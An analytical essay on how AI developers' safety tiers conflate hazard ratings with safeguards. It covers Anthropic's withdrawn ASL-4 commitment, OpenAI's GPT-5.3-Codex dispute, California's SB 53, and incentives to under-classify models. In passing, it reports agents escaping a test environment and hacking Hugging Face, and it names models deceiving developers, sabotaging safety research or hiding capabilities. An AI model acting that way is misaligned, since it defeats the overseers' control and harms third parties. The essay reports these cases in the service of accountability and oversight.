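A reader could easily have missed the withdrawal. Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 on its policy web page lists the new thresholds and the new commitment to reconsider them, but not the promise they replaced. The explanation is in the changelog at the end of the policy document. Lovely later amended his article to note that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change. Anyone checking a commitment should compare the two policy texts, or at least read the full changelog.

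The claim that Anthropic broke its policy by releasing Opus 4 without defining ASL-4 is false, because the policy in force no longer required that definition. But Anthropic did not do everything it promised in 2023, and the timing makes this more serious. A month before it dropped the promise to define ASL-4, Anthropic had warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards, so it knew it might soon have to keep that promise.

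### What the ambiguity caused and what the rewrite caused

One way to separate the ambiguous names from the withdrawn promise is to change only the names. Suppose that Anthropic had used separate names for hazards and safeguards from the start, and had promised to publish tests for "capability level 4" before training past the warning signs for "capability level 3". It could still have withdrawn that promise in March 2025, and Lovely could still have reported the withdrawal.

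If Anthropic had kept version 1.0, with its double meaning, Opus 4 would probably have met the trigger as the parenthesis defines it, and Anthropic would have been required to have the evaluation protocols. The launch broke no rule because Anthropic had rewritten version 1.0, not because its wording was ambiguous.

The ambiguity mainly made the argument harder to follow. Anthropic first replied that the levels now referred to safety measures, which was correct but didn't explain why the promise had lapsed. A company that redefines ASL-4 as a set of safeguards can still be bound by a promise to define it. The new meaning would have made the old promise harder to keep, because Anthropic had published ASL-4 thresholds but not an ASL-4 Standard. Anthropic needed to add only that it had withdrawn the commitment on March 31, and why.

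### Who decides what an unclear commitment means

Anthropic decides what ambiguous text in its own policy means. In versions 2.0 and 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said that where the text was "unintentionally ambiguous", it would follow the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and would aim to clarify the wording in the next update. Someone has to make such decisions quickly, but the rule means that when Anthropic says it complied, it may mean only that it complied with the policy as its executives read it. To test the claim, a reader needs to know whether the executives chose between readings and, if so, which one they chose.

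Outside review is of limited help in testing such a claim. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, covering only whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a capability report without checking whether its conclusion was correct.

Anthropic has also shown how to report an unclear case well, by disclosing a possible breach instead of quietly relying on the more convenient reading. In a review of its first year under the policy, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and admitted that its definition of the interval was ambiguous. It also disclosed that it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. The review reported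 two more substantive problems as well. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and Anthropic had not designed the tests in one area to provide the promised sixfold safety buffer. The company judged that all four issues posed minimal risk.

Anthropic has since clarified at least one trigger before a dispute arose. The threshold for automated research in version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement. The difference is large, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast if, for instance, they are short of computing power.

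Changes to the policy also change how much a claim of compliance covers. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reworked the old promise to pause when safeguards fell behind, as GovAI explains. The claim "Anthropic complies with its Responsible Scaling Policy" therefore meant something different in 2026 than in 2024.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

When a complaint was made against OpenAI in February 2026, the company left the text of its commitments unchanged but disputed what it meant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, states that the company was treating its new coding model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful and posted that the model "hits" High, as Fortune (2026) reported the same day.

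Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. The group alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for a model with High cyber capability and that OpenAI had launched a model without them. These safeguards are meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

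OpenAI answered that the safeguards also depend on long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. In a note in the system card, it admitted that its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone was enough. It wrote that it meant the safeguards are needed when this capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

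On the broader reading, OpenAI probably did not keep its commitment. It had decided to treat the model as High. In the system card, it acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

Under the narrower reading, it is unclear whether OpenAI kept its commitments. OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Some evidence suggests the model was autonomous. OpenAI reported improved "long-horizon autonomy" in simulated network attacks, and a US government testing center found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

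OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two parts of the trigger. It classified the model as High in cyber capability because it couldn't rule that level out, but it concluded that the safeguards weren't required because autonomy hadn't been demonstrated. If OpenAI had also needed to rule out autonomy, its lack of a good test would have counted in favor of the safeguards.

The narrower rule may well be better, because a model that hacks skillfully but loses track of its goal after an hour is less able to sabotage a laboratory than one that can work for days. But OpenAI explained its intention only when it released the model, and that is weaker evidence of what the commitment meant than the text it had already published. Anthropic had at least changed its policy before releasing Opus 4, so an outsider could establish which rule applied. OpenAI promised to clarify its wording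 later, which left people arguing about what the existing rule required.

### Why the wording now has legal weight

When Lovely wrote about Opus 4, a company that broke its safety policy risked mainly its reputation. That changed in January 2026, when California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. The law requires AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

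The law also forbids a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about implementing or complying with its framework. A separate ban covers such statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. Neither ban applies if the company made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

Under these rules, a developer has a plausible defense if a commitment has two reasonable readings and it honestly followed one. That defense is weaker if the developer knows how its audience will understand a phrase but relies on another meaning. For example, a developer might call a model "ASL-3" in a statement about safeguards when only the model's hazard is at that level. The label is true of the hazard, but the context may lead readers to believe that ASL-3 safeguards are in place.

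SB 53 would not have preserved the ASL-4 promise, because it lets companies revise their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low standard: a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, but must not violate it or lie about it. If the 2023 promise had been in a framework under this law, Anthropic could still have dropped it in March 2025, but could not have claimed afterwards to have kept it.

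New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The state's attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU's AI Act instead lets the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

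It is unclear whether California will enforce SB 53 over a disputed reading. Its attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation of the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

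Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately removes them during training and experiments, after assuring the public that it ran those experiments under strict control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has decided the case, but the complaint shows that prosecutors can challenge a company's claims about its safeguards without relying on SB 53.

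### Finding the framework a claim refers to

"We follow our safety framework" can now refer to more than one document at the same company. Since December 2025, Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The compliance framework sorts capabilities into its own tiers. It covers CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the voluntary policy has no thresholds for the last two.

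An ASL claim normally refers to Anthropic's voluntary policy. Breaking a promise made only in that policy doesn't automatically violate the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow. But a misleading statement about the promise could still violate SB 53, because the law also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern.

OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, and the Midas Project has already complained about the difference between them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes, alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that the newer document commits OpenAI to assessing each new model on four kinds of risk and assigning a tier from one to three for each. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year, partly because its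 system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices met specific regulations.

Each release is a new model, so the trigger is clear here, but it is unclear what OpenAI was required to do. If a system card has no tiers, OpenAI didn't publish them there, but it may have assigned them internally. A reader would have to check whether the framework requires OpenAI to assign the tiers, publish them, or both. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for Astra doesn't settle this, because it comes from the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

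## Judging whether cost pushed the classification down

A developer can keep every commitment attached to a tier and still have put the model in the wrong tier. Higher tiers cost money and delay launches, and at Anthropic and OpenAI the company that bears those costs also decides which tier applies. That gives it a reason to under-classify a model (place it lower than the evidence supports). The incentive alone doesn't show that a developer did this, so a reader has to look at how much money and time the developer stood to save on a particular model and whether its evidence is slanted toward the lower tier.

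### The incentive in numbers

Suppose the higher tier would cost a developer K in safeguards and delay. A low classification saves K but has probability p of causing a loss F, for example from a lawsuit, departing customers or an emergency withdrawal of the model. The expected loss is p × F, so a developer that cares only about its own finances classifies low when p × F is less than K, or equivalently when p is below K/F.

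All the figures in this table are invented.

| Cost of the higher tier (K) | Loss if a low classification goes wrong (F) | Break-even probability (K/F) |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $200 million | 20% |
| $10 million | $200 million | 5% |
| $40 million | $800 million | 5% |

In the first row, the developer chooses the low tier unless it thinks the loss is more than 20% likely. Either cutting the cost of the safeguards to a quarter or making the loss four times larger lowers this break-even point to 5%.

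The probability p is lower than the probability that the model is dangerous, because a dangerous model with weak safeguards may never cause harm that anyone traces back to it. Suppose that only one such model in four would cause its developer a loss (another invented figure). A 20% chance of loss then corresponds to an 80% chance that the model is dangerous, so a purely self-interested developer in the first row would keep the low tier until it was 80% sure of the danger. Anthropic's rule for ASL-3 required the company to adopt the higher tier as soon as it could no longer rule the danger out, which could happen at a far lower probability.

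F also leaves out other people's losses. If the same failure did $19.8 billion of damage to others, the total loss would be $20 billion, and spending $40 million to prevent it would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.2%. A company that counts only its own $200 million loss would not find the spending worthwhile until the probability reached 20%, which is a hundred times higher.

Even if Anthropic calls the hazard "CB-1" and keeps "ASL-3" for the safeguards, it still has to build the same classifiers, secure the same weights and delay the launch by as many weeks, so K is still $40 million and the break-even point is still 20%. Clearer names might raise p slightly by helping outsiders notice a mismatch, but this effect is weak compared with that of the cost.

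Two features of a policy matter more. The first is whether the classification automatically requires safeguards. If it does, all of K depends on a single judgment about the hazard, and the temptation to understate the hazard is strongest. If the company decides on safeguards separately, it can be candid about the hazard without incurring K, but that candor protects people only if the company then chooses adequate safeguards. The second is who classifies the model. An automatic requirement works best when the person judging the hazard doesn't pay for the safeguards.

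The model is crude. People who run AI companies care about things besides money, and a high hazard rating can even be good advertising, since it suggests a powerful product. But researchers can test the model in other industries. If it is right, ratings there should be most biased where a low rating saves the most money and where outsiders can check it least.

### Banks that rate their own risk

Bank regulation comes close to an experiment on this question. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the Basel II rules of 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default to calculate how much capital a loan needed, and a lower estimate meant less capital. The bank made the classification, a formula then determined its duty, and the cost of extra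 capital corresponded to K.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how this worked in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach. These banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the underlying models, so for several years only some of a bank's estimates determined its capital. The researchers looked for firms that had borrowed from two of these banks when only one had moved the relevant portfolio. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same firm would default within a year.

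The estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they determined the bank's capital, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. If regulators had used actual default rates for all the loans under the new approach, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, an increase of 76%.

The banks charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known the loans were risky. In an earlier draft of the study, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) reported average interest rates of 8.9% on loans under the new approach and 7.7% on the others. Between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans under the new approach defaulted each year, always more than the banks had estimated. The banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high for loans where the estimates had no effect on capital.

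The bias also varied as the incentive model predicts. It was larger at banks that were short of capital, at banks where lending made up more of the business, and for the safest-looking borrowers, where the formula turned a small reduction in the estimate into a large saving.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States by a different method. Large American loans often come from a group of banks, and each bank reports its own estimate of the same borrower's risk. They compared the reports of 15 banks on 14,870 of these loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the middle of the group and another's 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. The average estimate for a whole portfolio differed by as much as one percentage point between weakly and strongly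 capitalized banks, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

They also tested more innocent explanations. The errors were mostly in one direction, whereas incompetent banks would make errors in both. A given bank also reported less risk when its own capital was lower, which can't be explained by low-capital banks having a fixed, more relaxed attitude to risk. The journal versions of both studies, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) and Plosser and Santos (2018), report the same overall patterns.

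Behn and colleagues write that their findings are not about outright fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new approach, its estimate for the borrower didn't change significantly. The extra error was concentrated in loans the banks made after the reform. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it. A bank builds its risk models through hundreds of defensible choices about data and method, and a slight preference for the cheaper option each time is enough to produce these results without anyone lying. An AI company makes similar choices when it selects tests, sets pass marks and decides which surprising results to recheck.

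The bias appeared in the German data even though supervisors had to approve each bank's models in advance, and the bank had to have used them internally for at least three years and to validate them annually. An independent second opinion seems to have worked better. The German results were weaker for the very few firms that had a rating from an outside agency, and in the American data the link between low capital and low estimates was weaker for publicly listed borrowers, about whom more information is available.

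Regulators can also raise F. Colliard (2015), who modeled how banks choose which risk model to use, calls penalties for banks that reported low risk and then suffered abnormal losses "a powerful tool." He adds that the tool needs changes when the uncertainty is about rare, extreme events. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a developer could under-classify models for years before a catastrophe exposed it, and a fine afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

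Economists disagree about whether to give banks less discretion. Behn and colleagues think their evidence favors simpler rules, while Colliard argues that requirements that ignore risk are counterproductive in his model. People who write AI safety policies face a similar choice. Anthropic's rule of giving ASL-3 safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4 leaves little room to nudge a classification down, but it protects some models more than they need.

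The comparison with banks has limits. Economists could measure the banks' bias because they had data on thousands of loans, many of which defaulted. There are only a few frontier models, and none has caused the kind of catastrophe the tiers address. Banks also face binding regulation, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own policy. The bank studies show that when a firm's rating of itself automatically triggers obligations, the rating can be substantially biased, but they don't show whether a particular AI model is in the wrong tier.

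### Opus 4.6 and the automated-research threshold

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 is the AI decision that most resembles a bank's self-rating. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined the model did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

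The assessments had become subjective because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were now too easy for the models. The main remaining evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic also relied on this survey in its February Risk Report to argue that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds the evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion.

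The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and still ticked that box, and the survey would have looked unanimous. The survey was meant to rule the threshold out, and an answer that covers everything from 0% to just under 50% can't do that.

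Five of the 16 gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and prepared an updated review on that basis.

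Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied higher risk, which is worrying even if each conversation was fair. Some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the threshold in the opposite direction, but nobody asked them. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

Anthropic introduced the key table as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording, too, might lead employees to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that people can judge this accurately, because its own randomized trials had shown that software developers estimate AI's effect on their work poorly.

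METR's other major objection would apply even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while humans only chose the direction, research might still accelerate enough to be dangerous.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use in which no one credibly reported the model automating a risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of this criticism but did not, and it redacted nothing.

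The conclusion was probably right, but the case for it was weak, and most of the survey's flaws favored the reassuring answer. The incentive model predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if honest employees were confident that the AI model fell short of the threshold and wrote a quick survey to confirm it.

Another reason to doubt that cost explains the survey's flaws is that a higher classification would have cost Anthropic fairly little. Under the policy then in force, crossing AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. It also required a written case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic did much of this extra work anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write sabotage risk reports for all clearly more capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day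 it announced its determination.

The employees may have thought more was at stake, though. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants that it was a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The threshold in question required no ASL-4 safeguards, but an employee who took the title literally could have believed that a worrying answer would commit the company to a new and far more expensive set of safeguards. The confusing label could therefore have added to the pressure for a low rating, although there is no evidence that it changed anyone's answer.

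METR recommended more neutral wording, more participants and an answer option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than a 1% chance. Anthropic could remove another source of bias by following up with every participant or a random selection of them. These changes would be easy to make, and they would matter more now than in February. When METR wrote in November that later models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for faster AI progress, the company had a much stronger reason to avoid a higher rating, because it had tied ambitious security plans to that threshold.

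### The reworded threshold for novel weapons

A developer can also avoid a higher tier by redefining the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced its "significantly help" test for novel weapons with one based on whether a model can functionally substitute for scarce experts. The new test looks harder to meet, since a model can significantly help a team of specialists without being able to replace any of them.

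Anthropic says briefly on its policy page that the change makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". There is a good argument for that. Almost any competent model significantly helps a scientist in some way, as does a good library, so the old wording could eventually have covered models that added little danger. If novel weapons are hard to build mainly because very few people know how, a model becomes dangerous when it can substitute for those people.

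However, the change may well have affected a classification. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold but said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is nearly the old wording. On a plain reading, Mythos 5 might have met the February threshold, although "significantly" was vague enough for Anthropic to argue otherwise.

A stricter reading would have placed a limited burden on Anthropic. The company could have carried out much of its own plan for models above this threshold by extending its existing classifiers, but it would also have had to report whether it met its stricter recommendation for the industry. Admitting that it fell short would have been embarrassing, and closing the gap would have been expensive.

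None of this proves that cost was the motive. Anthropic rewrote a vague test as its models approached the threshold. A company would be likely to discover the vagueness at that point, but it would also most want a more lenient test then, so either explanation fits the edit and its timing. The bank researchers could separate the two explanations because they had two ratings of the same borrower, only one of which cost the bank anything. Nobody has a comparable pair of ratings for an AI model. An outsider could get closer by asking independent experts to apply both wordings to the same test results without telling them which rating would be more expensive. Anthropic could help by publishing its judgment under both the old and new wording whenever it moves a threshold.

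### When Anthropic chose the more expensive tier

Anthropic's precautionary activation of ASL-3 for Opus 4 is the strongest evidence against the view that cost alone pushed the classification down. A developer trying to save money would have used the uncertainty about that model to stay at ASL-2.

How well this predicts future decisions depends on the cost of the safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had managed the ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It had also reduced the tier's requirements shortly before the launch, by excluding more kinds of insider from the security standard's scope. A company that accepts safeguards at a reasonable cost may decide differently when they cost much more.

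Anthropic expects safeguards to cost more at higher levels. It wrote that the strong protections it had envisioned for those levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited RAND's finding that SL5, a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. The incentive to under-classify is strongest when a developer can't meet a tier's requirements however much it spends, because an honest classification would then require it to stop.

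Anthropic said it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards to make compliance easy, but had decided against it because that would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it rewrote the policy to make many of its future safeguards nonbinding public goals.

In the incentive model, that rewrite separates much of K from the classification. Anthropic can now say that a model is very dangerous without automatically being required to add safeguards it can't build, so it has less incentive to deny the danger. It should therefore rate hazards more honestly, though the ratings should compel less action. Readers can probably trust a version 3 report's statements about capability somewhat more, but they have less reason to assume that a high rating led to any action.

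Anthropic has also slightly changed who checks its classifications. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that appoints members of the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request a review of the August report and thinks it should at least request one for the next. The METR reviews show that such a check can get errors corrected without anyone having to establish motives. Within weeks, outsiders found a miscounted answer in a survey of 16 people.

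### Over-protection in laboratories

Tying safeguards tightly to a hazard rating can also produce too much protection, and the World Health Organization (WHO) came to think this had happened in laboratories. The foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) describes a "misconception" that an organism's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. Earlier editions had presented the two scales as a starting point, but many users had turned them into a rule that Risk Group 3 organisms belong in a BSL-3 laboratory and Risk Group 4 organisms in a BSL-4 laboratory.

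The two scales always had different names, but people merged them anyway. Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues note in *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards* that both scales use the same numbers and that people wrongly treated them as equivalent. As a result, laboratories did not routinely assess the risk of their particular work. Anthropic's numbered thresholds have led to the same mistake, as the survey about "ASL 4" shows.

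The researchers, who were contributing to the new manual, give Ebola as an example. Laboratories typically handled such viruses only in high-containment facilities, whatever the procedure, which "might have contributed to unnecessary proliferation of costly high containment labs". These facilities need complex ventilation and waste systems that many countries can't afford to run without donors. Spending on them can leave ordinary laboratories less safe. The added engineering may also do little to improve safety, because most recent laboratory infections came from human failings such as poor training or misused protective equipment.

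In the fourth edition, WHO replaced the fixed link with an assessment of each task. Its examples involve an organism that spreads through the air, infects people in small doses and responds to treatment. Running a genetic test on an inactivated sample carries a very low risk and needs only basic precautions. Growing more than 10 liters of the live organism to infect animals through the air carries a high risk and calls for safety cabinets and breathing protection. The organism's inherent danger is the same in both cases. WHO (2021) says this flexibility lets laboratories make the best use of limited resources.

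This is good evidence that a rigid link could plausibly lead to over-protection, but it is weaker than the bank evidence. Kojima and colleagues say only that the link "might have" led to unnecessary laboratories, and they do not count those laboratories. They were also arguing for a reform they were helping to write.

The direction of the error still fits the incentive model. Banks rated the risk of their own loans, a high risk rating cost them money, and their ratings came out too low. National authorities commonly assign organisms to risk groups, and donors often help pay for the laboratories, so the people choosing the higher level did not always bear its full cost. Who pays may largely determine whether a rigid link between hazard and safeguards leads to too little protection or too much.

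WHO's solution brings back some of the banks' problem, because a laboratory that assesses its own work also pays for the precautions. Under the manual, a laboratory must not raise the level of risk it considers acceptable instead of finding the money: "Resources must be made available or work should not proceed." Anthropic's original promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind worked the same way, and the company found it the hardest part of the old policy to keep on its own.

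## Writing a claim that states hazard and safeguards separately

Tying costly safeguards to a hazard rating tempts a company to rate its models too low, but it can also get the safeguards built. This second effect is the best reason to keep a single label, and anyone proposing clearer wording should try to preserve it.

### What the single label did well

When Anthropic replaced its old policy in February 2026, it wrote that the policy had succeeded as an "internal forcing function" because staff had to treat certain safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It also credited the ASL-3 deployment standard with pushing it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers for weapons-related content. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers.

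A short label like ASL-3 is useful because an engineer who hears that the next model may reach it learns both that the model may be dangerous and that a known set of work is due before launch. The label also makes the promised safeguards hard to separate from the hazard that triggers them, since a manager who agrees that a model is ASL-3 has more or less agreed to pay for them.

The evidence for this is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and nobody knows what the company would have built without the policy. Still, the safeguards were ready when they were needed for Opus 4, so the claim is plausible.

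But this argument supports a firm rule more than a shared name. The pressure to finish the safeguards came from a rule that a model at a certain threshold could not launch without certain safeguards. Anthropic gave thresholds and safeguards separate names in October 2024, seven months before it activated the ASL-3 Standard, and the pressure evidently continued. "A model that may have reached CBRN-3 needs the ASL-3 Standard" is a little longer than "an ASL-3 model needs ASL-3 measures", but it is just as strict.

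### Choosing what the levels name

A policy writer has several alternatives to the single label, and each leaves the reader with a different question.

| What the policy names | Example | What a reader learns | What a reader still has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and safeguards together | Anthropic's version 1.0 | The two are supposed to match | Do they match? |
| Safeguards only | Anthropic's versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Which set of protections the developer means | What can the model do? |
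| Capability only | Google DeepMind's critical capability levels; OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" | Which dangerous ability is at issue | Which protections are running? |
| Capability and safeguards on separate scales | Risk groups and biosafety levels | Both | Where do the protections apply? |
| No levels, but a written argument about risk | Anthropic's version 3 recommendations for the industry | Why the developer considers the risk acceptable | How does this compare with other developers? |

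The advantage of naming only the safeguards is that a developer can usually establish which ones it has switched on, even when it can't establish what a model can do. The weakness is that the name tends to become a label for the model again. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave every derivative of a model the same designation as the original. One derivative is Claude Gov, a version for US national security work whose most capable edition is based on Sonnet 4.5, an ASL-3 model. Claude Gov therefore counts as ASL-3, but Anthropic does not require the ASL-3 classifiers for it and did not monitor how people used it, relying instead on the government's security clearances and isolated networks. Those protections may well be adequate, but "ASL-3" describes them poorly.

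Google DeepMind's critical capability levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm if the developer took no precautions. A scale like this makes it harder to mistake good safeguards for a harmless model, but it still needs a clear rule for what each level requires. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, both sides accepted that OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity but disagreed about which safeguards that required.

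Hazard and safeguards can be rated on separate scales, and Anthropic has come close to doing this. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. It separately states that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Even so, the product names are ambiguous too. Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.1 as the version with "more permissive safeguards" for vetted customers, but a few pages later, where it explains its tests, it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards". The name appears to refer to both a product and a model with its safeguards removed for testing. Only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, but it also powers Claude Security, a code-scanning product open to every Claude Enterprise customer. Customers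 of that product presumably get much narrower use of the model, which is one more reason to describe safeguards by access route.

If a policy has two scales, they should not use the same numbers, since matching numbers misled both laboratories and people at Anthropic. Using letters for hazards and numbers for safeguards would make such mistakes less likely.

### Replacing levels with an argument

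For future capabilities, version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaces levels with a "strong argument" about risk. Unlike a level, an argument has to connect the model's abilities, the safeguards and the likely attackers, and it can show that a low risk depends on only one of them.

GovAI's researchers reacted rather negatively to version 3 at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They grew more positive as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports for covering models used only inside the company and explaining why Anthropic decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer was doing in a structured way in early 2026. They also prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. Their main reservation about the reports is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

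The most serious objection to arguments is that they are hard to compare. Anthropic concedes in version 3.4 that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It also promises that if all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own models until it does. Knowing whether that promise applies requires comparing the companies' safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information. Shared levels would at least give the comparison a starting point.

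Like the arguments, the conclusions are hard to compare. Mowshowitz points out that no strict definition separates "very low" risk from "low" or "medium", so the choice between them is "kind of vibey".

Arguments are also harder to enforce, because their strength is a matter of opinion, whereas an inspector can check whether a classifier was running on a given day. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies, ideally under national regulation, decide which arguments are good enough. Until then, its policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information an outside researcher would need, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

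Levels are less enforceable than they look, though, since even the ASL-3 Standard set no numerical threshold for "robust". An outsider can also find the weak step in an argument, as METR did with Anthropic's February case on automated research. METR would have had no argument to examine if Anthropic had stated only "ASL-3".

The useful parts of a long risk report may be the most specific. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the 186-page document, calls the risk ratings the least interesting part and recommends the incident accounts because they make specific claims that could turn out to be false. A developer could put more facts of that kind at the start of its argument, under the same headings for every model. Readers could then compare two developers' facts even if they disagreed about whose argument was better.

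### A template

Six fields cover what a reader needs to know about one model and one hazard.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Threshold and domain | The dangerous ability in plain words, and which kinds of weapon or attack the tests covered |
| Capability state and date | Ruled out, not ruled out, or established, with the date of that judgment |
| Required standard | The safeguards the policy demands in that state, with the policy's version number |
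| Protections in force | What is running on each access route, and on how much of the traffic |
| Known gaps and exemptions | Who gets fewer safeguards, how many people that is, what replaces the safeguards, and which attackers are out of scope |
| Who checked | Each reviewer, which field they checked and what they could see |

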